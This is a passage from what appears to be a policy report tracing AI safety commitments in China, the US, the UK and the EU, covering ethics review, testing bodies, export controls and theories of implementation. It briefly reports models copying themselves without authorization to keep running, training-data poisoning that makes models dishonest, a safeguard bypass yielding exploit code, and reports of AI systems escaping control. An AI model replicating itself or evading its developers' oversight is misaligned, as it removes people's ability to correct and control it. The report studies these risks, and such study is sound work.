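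An official connected with the latest framework seems to agree that tests are missing. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology center, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails.

### Emergency response

In the 2025 AI Plus Opinions, the State Council promised systems for risk warning and emergency response. TC260 published guidelines for AI emergencies on September 22, 2025. A week earlier, it had made preventing loss of control a principle of version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, but it did not include that principle in the guidelines.

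According to Concordia AI, the guidelines cover incidents involving content, data and cyberattacks. Companies rate an incident on four levels based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The highest level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the next includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Companies should set up response teams, run drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators.

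On severe risks, the guidelines make only a few brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and do not mention loss of control or weapons. If an agent copied itself onto another company's servers, its developer could perhaps report a cyberattack, but the guidelines do not explain how to find the copies or whom to warn. The teams and reporting channels would still be useful, and TC260 could add a category for such cases without building a new system. The guidelines therefore put the promise of emergency response into practice for ordinary incidents, but not yet for the worst ones.

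### The 2026 ethics review measures

In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures for reviewing the ethics of AI research and development. The measures turn many themes of the 2019 principles and 2021 norms into a procedure.

Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies must set up an ethics committee if their AI work could pose ethical risks, for instance to health, human dignity or public order. The draft required one only "where conditions permit", but officials removed that phrase. According to Geopolitechs' translation, a project leader submits the research plan, data sources, expected uses, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members, with expertise including AI, ethics and law, then consider the project's benefits, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and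 privacy protection. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. Two members can handle a low-risk project. Committees review approved projects again at least once a year.

Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, whom a provincial or central government department organizes:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health
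- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilize people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that involve safety or health risks

After the experts' review, the committee makes the final decision, and it checks these projects every six months.

Local and central authorities can also set up service centers, which review projects for organizations without a suitable committee, train staff and give advice. A center may carry out the experts' review too, but not for a project it has already reviewed. This rule is a sensible addition to the draft, but a more common conflict of interest remains because most committees will belong to the company whose projects they judge.

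The list of projects that need expert review does not clearly cover some dangerous ones, such as a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities or one that can help design a virus. Projects can also skip the review if they already need filing or approval under the rules for algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and if those rules include ethical requirements. Most public chatbots need such a filing, so the CAC's test, which focuses heavily on content, could replace expert review for the products with the most users.

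Much of the practical detail for the measures has not been written yet. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), both state-affiliated, have announced plans for standards on how to assess ethical risk, run committees and service centers, and conduct reviews, and on the skills reviewers need. Until these standards appear, two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same project and both comply with the measures. The measures set no fines of their own but refer to penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and science.

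Committees must register on a national platform and submit annual reports, but the measures don't require anyone to publish the reports. The duty to review is now binding, which is more than the State Council promised in 2017. There is no way to verify whether committees ever stop or change a project.

### What state-affiliated evaluators test

CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates parts of CAICT's November 2025 report, which covers tests of how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu write code. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". It also found that a Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it.

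In February 2026 CAICT added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the benchmark. But according to Concordia AI, the tests it announced for the first half of the year cover only some of these new subjects. The results CAICT published in 2025 also covered less than the original benchmark. Its first results of 2026 were for agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

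Shanghai AI Lab has done more on severe risks. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The lab used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Its researchers also put 21 models in situations where copying themselves would help them meet a goal or keep running, and more than half tended to do so without authorization. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which covers a later round of tests, found that contaminating 1–5% of the training data could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

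These results have few formal consequences. Companies volunteer for CAICT's tests and receive certificates, and CAICT publishes most results without naming the model. A poor score may embarrass a developer in private, but there is no public case of a regulator delaying a model because of one. According to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, reported by ChinAI, regular red-teaming is not required for frontier AI, and oversight depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". By contrast, a chatbot that fails the content test cannot legally launch.

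Voluntary commitments have not filled the gap. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments that included red-teaming and dedicated safety teams, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology asked them for details of what they had done. The Chinese companies that signed similar international commitments in Seoul had not fulfilled them by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers, though compliance by companies elsewhere was also uneven.

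China committed to having "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. It has these capabilities for content. It also has testers who can assess AI systems for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't require anyone to use them, so that part of the commitment is diluted.

### Severe risks and political control

Researchers disagree about what this record means. Some think Chinese institutions are taking severe risks more seriously, and the trend in the documents supports this view. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", which put almost the same words as the 2021 norms in a statement by the country's leader. Within three years TC260 went from a single sentence on loss of control to a text that includes reported cases, and it created a working group led by the head of a laboratory that studies such cases. Concordia AI, the source for much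 of this evidence, is a member of WG9 and works with that laboratory, so it knows the subject well but is not a detached observer.

China Media Project argues that outsiders mistake shared vocabulary for shared aims. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the 2024 commitments also contributed to standards that put political security first. A researcher at the project asked three approved chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's work, while the third mixed suggestions with official messages. When asked about democratization in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed. The test was small, but its results are what one would expect from the filing rules.

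The argument dates from mid-2025, before versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, but it still describes what companies must do much more accurately than the optimistic view does. Sheehan and Singer, whose work China Media Project criticizes, also conclude that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Such control does not explain all of the rules, however. The ban on virtual partners for children and the questions on discrimination protect people in ways that have little to do with the Party's hold on power.

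The two concerns can also support each other. A party that wants to control what AI systems write has good reason to fear systems it cannot control, and Sheehan and Singer partly read version 2.0 this way. The government has not redefined its original promise either, because the 2017 plan already put national security first in its discussion of anquan.

The CAC could add severe risks to its filing test fairly easily. It already has the power to keep a model off the market, and it could adapt Shanghai AI Lab's tests for deception and self-replication. But the test would still miss models that companies use only internally, and a company would probably try a model with new and dangerous abilities internally first.

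## Safety institutes and promised laws traced over time

A case history follows one institution, rule or bill from the promise to the present. It can show when a commitment changed, who changed it and what reason they gave, which a comparison of two strategies written years apart usually can't. Officials tend to give the reasons that sound best, so it is useful to compare those reasons with what they do later.

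### The American reporting rule

In its main provisions on powerful models, Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report to the government and gave agencies guidance and testing tasks. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. NIST published its guidance on the risks of generative AI on time, in July 2024.

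Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal the "dangerous" order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered a review of all actions agencies had taken under it, and told them to suspend or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI.

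The duty to report ended at once because the government stopped asking for reports, but NIST's guidance was already public and companies could go on using it. The revocation came six months before the AI Action Plan, so in between there was no federal strategy on advanced AI to compare with the old one.

### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to do much of this testing. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. Biden's order had not created the institute, so revoking the order did not close it.

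Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new center as "pro-innovation, pro-science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and his promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards were already voluntary, so they had not limited anyone.

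The center's tasks changed less than its name. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. The old institute had already worked on most of these weapons and hacking risks, and had led a group of agencies on national security testing since November 2024. NIST (2025) kept the center within its own organization and made it industry's main government contact for testing. The most significant change is the word "demonstrable", which gives officials a reason to ignore risks that nobody has yet seen, such as a future model that resists control.

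In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired them within days, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). The head of NIST is now acting director. The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

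The center has also stopped publishing its research. In August 2026, the Wilson Center counted the center's published evaluations of Chinese models among the successes of the AI Action Plan, and members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Both were right because the center had published evaluations and then stopped, so verdicts on implementation should be dated.

Some work continues with outside partners. In October, Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems, released a chemistry benchmark developed with the center. This is useful safety research, although the company published it rather than the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that government officials chose the subject. The test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran it on about 30 leading models. The models usually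 answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to detect softened findings while the center publishes nothing.

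By then the center had its third name. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June the House Science Committee had advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

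### The revision of NIST's risk framework

NIST published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. The online edition now opens with a notice that a revised version is in progress. The notice cites the AI Action Plan's instruction to cut references to diversity and other subjects.

NIST has not yet changed the framework in response to the instruction. The version on its website still includes guidance that organizations prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. That passage is about who takes part in decisions. The framework also lists the management of harmful bias among the features of a trustworthy system, and the instruction does not clearly cover that. If NIST also deleted the material on bias, companies would lose official guidance on testing for discrimination, which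 matters much more than the first passage.

### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and then sets up a process for examining new models before release.

Agencies develop a classified benchmark to measure how good models are at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They also work with the government to choose those partners, so that the operators of critical systems can fix weaknesses before attackers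 find them. All of this is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had planned to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes in the signed version. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order allows 30. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted. Ten days later, the Commerce Secretary took a much more forceful step.

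### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, with strong safeguards to keep it from helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license before any foreign person can use either model; Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
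| June 26 | The department exempts certain trusted partners for Mythos 5; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes the voluntary framework but does not publish it |

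The controls formally applied only to foreigners, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several weaker models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison is the right one, because a bypass matters much less if it only gives people what they can get elsewhere.

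A senior official gave a different explanation in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and saying that its conduct had damaged trust. This complaint is as much about the company's behavior as about the model. It is hard to check because the official was anonymous and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

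Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says that it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Lutnick then withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

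The legal basis was unusual. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It had never treated an AI model itself, rather than the model's weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Since 2009 it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

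### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company applies before it sells a product, an agency judges the application against known criteria, and the company can challenge a refusal. Executive Order 14409 does not create such a system. According to an analysis published by Just Security, a law and policy forum, Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new statute, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

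Those who call the order licensing point to what happened next. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do. After seeing Anthropic lose its newest models overnight, OpenAI agreed to a limited release and waited for approval before a broad one. An essay in *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", which its author had predicted when Trump signed it.

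The government restricted one developer's models for 18 days, and a second developer complied with a request. No company is publicly known to have refused such a request and released its model anyway, so the consequences of doing so are unknown. A court could also rule the export controls unlawful, which would remove most of the threat. The framework is legally voluntary, but that may matter little to a company deciding whether to ignore a request from the White House.

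The arrangement lacks the protection of a proper license. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the "worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and came after the release. The government has not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has access to it. Conner argues that a president could in theory give early access to political allies or hold back a competitor of a favored company. There is no evidence that this has happened, but suspicion was predictable because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its military contracts.

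Some secrecy is justified, since a published test of hacking ability would help developers train models to pass it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise, which is to keep the tests classified but publish a threshold, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether they face a review. A Semafor columnist offers a less sinister explanation for the secrecy, that the government has little to reveal because it hasn't yet worked out how to evaluate these models.

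Many of the critics want more regulation, on a better legal footing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued a week before the controls that the order had the right structure but should have been mandatory. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

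### Whether safety returned as national security

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Measures of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Report training runs and red-teaming results | Offer access up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Which models | Those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities |
| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary, but export controls used once |
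| Power over release | None | None in the order; considerable in practice |
| Risks | Weapons and cyberattacks, with civil rights elsewhere in the order | Cyberattacks |

Part of the safety agenda did return. The government again wants to examine the most capable models early, and it took a model off the market, which Biden never did. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes this as the "securitisation of frontier AI". The policy also protects civilians. Trump's order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and an AI-assisted attack that disables a hospital's computers is a safety failure for its patients.

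The order still leaves out the rest of the agenda, including discrimination and loss of control. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing a pathogen might never become a "covered frontier model". A cyber benchmark could catch some models that pose a risk of loss of control, but it measures whether a model can break into a system, not whether it would do so unasked.

The administration has answered that second question with voluntary measures. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would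 monitor the pact.

In June 2025 Lutnick complained about regulation being imposed in the name of national security. A year later he cited national security when he signed the most drastic restriction that any American government had put on an AI model.

### Britain's institute and its missing bill

The British institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. They said it would also run a team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

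This looks very like the American change that came four months later, but the institute's work has developed differently. The institute kept its research on whether models might escape human control and later set up the alignment grants program. It also kept some work on AI's effects on society, including people's emotional reliance on chatbots, and has continued to publish. Its funding has grown to £240 million. Anthropic lists it among the organizations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before release.

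The British institute's remit therefore narrowed on discrimination and widened slightly on crime, while its core work on advanced models expanded. The change reduced support within government for people worried mainly about biased algorithms. It took very little away from work on dangerous models, although the word "safety" was dropped from the institute's name.

The institute still depends on companies' goodwill because it has no legal right to see their models. The promised law on frontier AI could have given it that right.

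| Date | What ministers said or did |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | In the King's Speech, which sets out the legislative program, promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, but listed no bill |
| January 2025 | Promised to consult on legislation and to make the institute a statutory body |
| June 2025 | Indicated that they wanted a broader AI bill, also covering copyright, in a later session of Parliament |
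| January 2026 | Published a progress update that mentioned neither the consultation nor the institute's legal status |

Each promise was a little weaker or later than the one before. Ministers never announced that they had abandoned the bill, so its supporters had no clear moment to object. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the government was delaying partly to align with the Trump administration. A more ordinary explanation is that the government wanted the bill to cover copyright. This probably made it harder to pass, because artists and technology companies were already fighting over whether developers may train models on protected work.

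By January 2026, the UK government had weakened its commitment to legislate and had not put the institute on a statutory footing. The institute has done excellent work without legal powers, but a company that stopped cooperating with it would break no law, and a future government could close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

### China's AI Law and its safety association

China's State Council publishes a legislative plan each year. In its 2023 and 2024 plans, it listed a draft AI Law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. In 2025 it dropped the named law from the plan and promised only to advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI.

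An entry in these plans is a weaker commitment than it sounds, because "preparing to submit" gives no date and bills often stay on the list for years. Even so, Chinese scholars had taken the plan seriously enough to publish at least two full model laws. Replacing a named draft with a general line was still a retreat. It fits the definition of dilution better than dropping, because the State Council continued to promise some kind of legislation.

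Supporters of the change argue that China doesn't need one large law because legislators can amend existing statutes, as they did with the Cybersecurity Law, and regulators can write narrow rules for labels, chatbots or AI companions as problems appear. Chinese officials call this style "small, fast and flexible". One practical advantage is speed. The internet regulator had rules on generative AI in force within nine months of ChatGPT's release, while the EU is still postponing parts of its single comprehensive act.

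The main weakness is that ministries have limited power without the legislature. Their rules can impose only limited penalties, and one ministry cannot settle who is responsible when its rules overlap with another's. The generative AI rules also leave out models that companies use only internally, a gap that a national law could close. Piecemeal rules work well for known products but less well for dangers not yet assigned to a regulator.

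China's 2017 plan promised the beginnings of a legal and ethical system for AI by 2025. It did not promise a single comprehensive AI law, so the regulations that now exist are enough to meet its modest goal.

China also has a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, at least for diplomatic purposes. The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact and lets Chinese experts speak jointly abroad.

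The Chinese association has no known power to demand access to a model or delay a launch, and no published budget. Its members have laboratories and staff, and some run serious tests, but they did so before the association existed. Comparing it with the British institute would make China look weaker on safety than it is, because China's internet regulator, not the association, decides which chatbots may launch. Neither of China's top-level AI strategies promised a body of this kind, so there is no commitment to grade.

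### The EU's withdrawn liability directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems whose workings they cannot see. Such people normally have to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could also, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused the system's output, unless the company proved otherwise.

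The Commission announced in its work programme of February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and that it would consider whether to propose something else. Many governments had doubted that the directive was needed, and Parliament's committees were divided. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, since each country would have written its own version. Axel Voss, the German member of Parliament who was guiding the proposal through the chamber, opposed the withdrawal and blamed pressure from industry.

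The official reason, lack of agreement, was at least partly true, since two and a half years of talks had produced little. But the Commission withdrew the proposal while Voss was still working on it, and while promising to cut regulation generally. Lack of agreement explains the directive's difficulties better than the timing of its withdrawal.

The revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product, makes claims easier to prove, and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A person hurt by a faulty medical system could use it, but a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool generally could not, because it does not cover lost job opportunities. That applicant must rely on national law and existing rules against discrimination, and still has to find out how the system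 reached its decision.

### What became of each commitment

| Commitment | Original form | Present form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: reports on powerful models | Mandatory under the 2023 order | No such duty under federal strategy | Dropped, January 2025 |
| US: a body to test advanced AI | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISSI, focused on national security and no longer publishing its research | Partly redefined, 2025; diluted, 2026 |
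| US: NIST risk framework | Voluntary guidance, 2023 | Same text, with a revision in progress | Still in place; cuts ordered, July 2025 |
| US: government access before release | Voluntary framework ordered in June 2026 | Reportedly finished but unpublished | Unverifiable |
| UK: a body to test advanced AI | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | AI Security Institute, with more money and less work on bias | Operationalized; remit narrowed, 2025 |
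| UK: a legal basis for the institute | Promised in January 2025 | Absent from the January 2026 update | Not delivered by January 2026 |
| UK: law on the most powerful models | Legislation promised in July 2024 | No consultation or bill by January 2026 | Diluted |
| China: AI Law | Named draft in the 2023 and 2024 plans | General promise of AI legislation in the 2025 plan | Diluted, 2025 |
| EU: liability for harm from AI | Proposed directive, 2022 | Withdrawn; product liability law covers some harms | Dropped, 2025 |

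## Why commitments survive, weaken or disappear

When a government weakens a promise, officials usually give a specific reason, such as a delayed standard or a lack of agreement. Since the 1970s, researchers who study policy implementation (what happens between a decision and its results) have looked for general causes. They mostly studied jobs programs, schools and health services, but much of what they found also applies to AI strategies.

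### Chains of approvals

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's book *Implementation* (1973) is about a federal project to create permanent jobs for minorities in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration was to fund a hangar and a terminal, and the company leasing the terminal would expand and hire minority workers (O'Toole 2011, *The EDA in Oakland*). The project had funding, local leaders seemed to support it and there was little open conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many people had to approve the project and then stick to what they had agreed.

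Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, states that the more links there are between a government's intention and the result, the less likely the two are to match. This is because the chances of success at each link multiply. If a safety rule needs 20 independent approvals, each with a 95% chance, the chance of getting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Chance of each approval | 5 approvals | 10 approvals | 20 approvals |
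|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Approvals are seldom independent, because officials answer to the same president or cabinet, draw on the same budget and watch what their colleagues do. If all 20 offices follow the same signal from above, the chance that they all approve is 95%, compared with 36% if they decide independently. If instead every concession to one office annoys another, the chance falls below 36%. It could even be zero if each office objects in a different 5% of situations, since one of them would always object.

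Officials can also try again after a refusal. With one more independent attempt at each approval, the chance of getting all 20 rises to about 95%. Or they can reduce the number of approvals, as the European standards bodies did when they decided to skip the Formal Vote on delayed drafts.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities in this model and concluded that it fits only one special case of implementation. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted the theory to their story afterwards. The 36% therefore illustrates how small risks add up, but it is not a reliable forecast for any particular AI rule.

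In the model, each approval is also a yes or a no, but many AI commitments survived in a weaker form. The same arithmetic may describe this weakening better. If each of 20 offices approves a promise but cuts 5% of what reaches it, about 36% of the original is left.

Ending a commitment can take far fewer approvals than starting one. Dozens of offices worked on Biden's 2023 executive order, and Trump revoked it with one signature. Repealing or amending a statute usually takes many approvals, as passing it did, so the process that makes a commitment hard to turn into law also protects it afterwards. The EU, for example, needed about eight months and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems.

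### Ambiguity and conflict

The political scientist Richard Matland proposed in 1995 that implementation depends on how vague a policy is and how much organizations disagree about it. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle, 2021) describes all four of Matland's types of implementation. The examples below from other fields come from *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*.

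| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What decides the outcome | Example from another field | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources and clear orders | Eradicating smallpox | NIST's 2019 plan for AI standards |
| Political | Low | High | Who has more power | Public transit | The US duty to report on powerful models |
| Experimental | High | Low | Who happens to be involved locally | Head Start, an American program for young children | Responsible AI in British councils |
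| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of local coalitions | Youth employment agencies | References to diversity in NIST's risk framework |

Matland regarded these as regions on a continuous scale, and a commitment can move between them. "Trustworthy AI" caused little conflict in the EU's 2018 plan because it did not yet require anything. Conflict grew once the AI Act gave companies duties and deadlines for meeting them. A vague commitment is therefore easy to adopt but hard to check, and making it precise attracts opponents because they can see exactly what it requires.

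People also disagree about whether a policy is vague. Garashi and colleagues interviewed 56 people about drug safety monitoring in Jordan, Oman and Kuwait. In Kuwait, everyone at the national center thought the policy was clear, but many of the company employees who had to follow it did not. Clear goals, training and a plan with realistic dates had reduced confusion in Jordan and Oman. AI ministries could easily miss similar confusion if they ask only their own staff whether the guidance is clear.

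### Compliance on paper

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* why an organization may adopt a policy without changing what it does. Organizations gain legitimacy and resources by setting up the structures that outsiders expect. They then keep these structures separate from their daily work, a practice Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and relax internal control because close inspection could expose the gap.

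This would explain why nearly all the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read endorse ethical AI but fewer than half propose laws or regulations. It is also consistent with some American agencies giving the title of chief AI officer to someone who already had another main job.

Formal requirements can still change what agencies do. The Department of Veterans Affairs had taken four high-impact systems out of use by the April 2026 deadline. Its officials had to answer specific questions about each system, which is harder to do for show than appointing someone.

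The theory is also difficult to test from outside. An ethics committee that never stops a project might be decoupled from the work, or it might be so effective that nobody submits a bad proposal. Annual reports could help outsiders tell which is true, but Chinese committees don't have to publish theirs.

### Fragmented authority in China

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied China's energy bureaucracy in the 1980s and found that carrying out Beijing's orders involved bargaining between officials. A ministry and a province have the same formal rank, so neither can give the other binding orders. Their officials have to reach an agreement or persuade a leader above both of them to intervene. Lieberthal called this system "fragmented authoritarianism".

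AI policy has many of the same features. The internet regulator and the industry ministry have separate standards committees, and ten bodies had to sign the ethics review measures. Provinces adapted the 2017 plan to their own interests, setting economic targets that add up to more than the national ones. The theory may also help explain the retreat from a single AI Law, because such a law would have to settle which ministry is in charge when ministries' rules overlap.

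The bargaining theory seems to fit the internet regulator's chatbot rules less well, since they were in force within nine months of ChatGPT's release. Supporters could plausibly reply that leaders cared about political content and forced an agreement. But a theory that attributes slow rules to bargaining and fast ones to leaders' attention can explain either outcome after the event. A fairer test is to predict what happens next. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should remain under human control, so if leaders' attention matters most, binding tests for loss of control should follow fairly soon.

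### What happened in British councils

In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) studied the last stage of a national commitment, where local staff decide what to do with it. Their case study was support for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where councils have strict legal duties and hold very sensitive records. Between June and August 2025, they interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar organizations for 30–45 minutes each, then grouped the answers into themes and compared them with policy documents.

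National guidance in 2024 told civil servants never to put personal or sensitive information into public AI tools. Interviewees said council staff were secretly pasting internal case notes into them anyway. One reported ChatGPT traffic from "over a thousand users a month" at their council. Another said the council's responsible AI policy was long, full of jargon and "buried somewhere".

| Problem | What interviewees described |
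|---|---|
| Unapproved use of AI | Staff learning by themselves or from colleagues, often with public tools |
| Dependence on large suppliers | Few alternatives, and slow responses to councils' requests |
| Lack of skills | Little formal training; government figures put digital and data staff at 2% of the local workforce, against 6% across the public sector |
| Lack of shared measures | Estimates of hours saved, but little tracking of errors, complaints or unequal results |
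| Unclear accountability | People formally responsible for AI who lack the authority or skills to control it |

One social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment, and the summary contained something completely different from the original. If she had not read it, her client might have received the wrong care plan. Human oversight caught the error because she had the time and the habit of checking.

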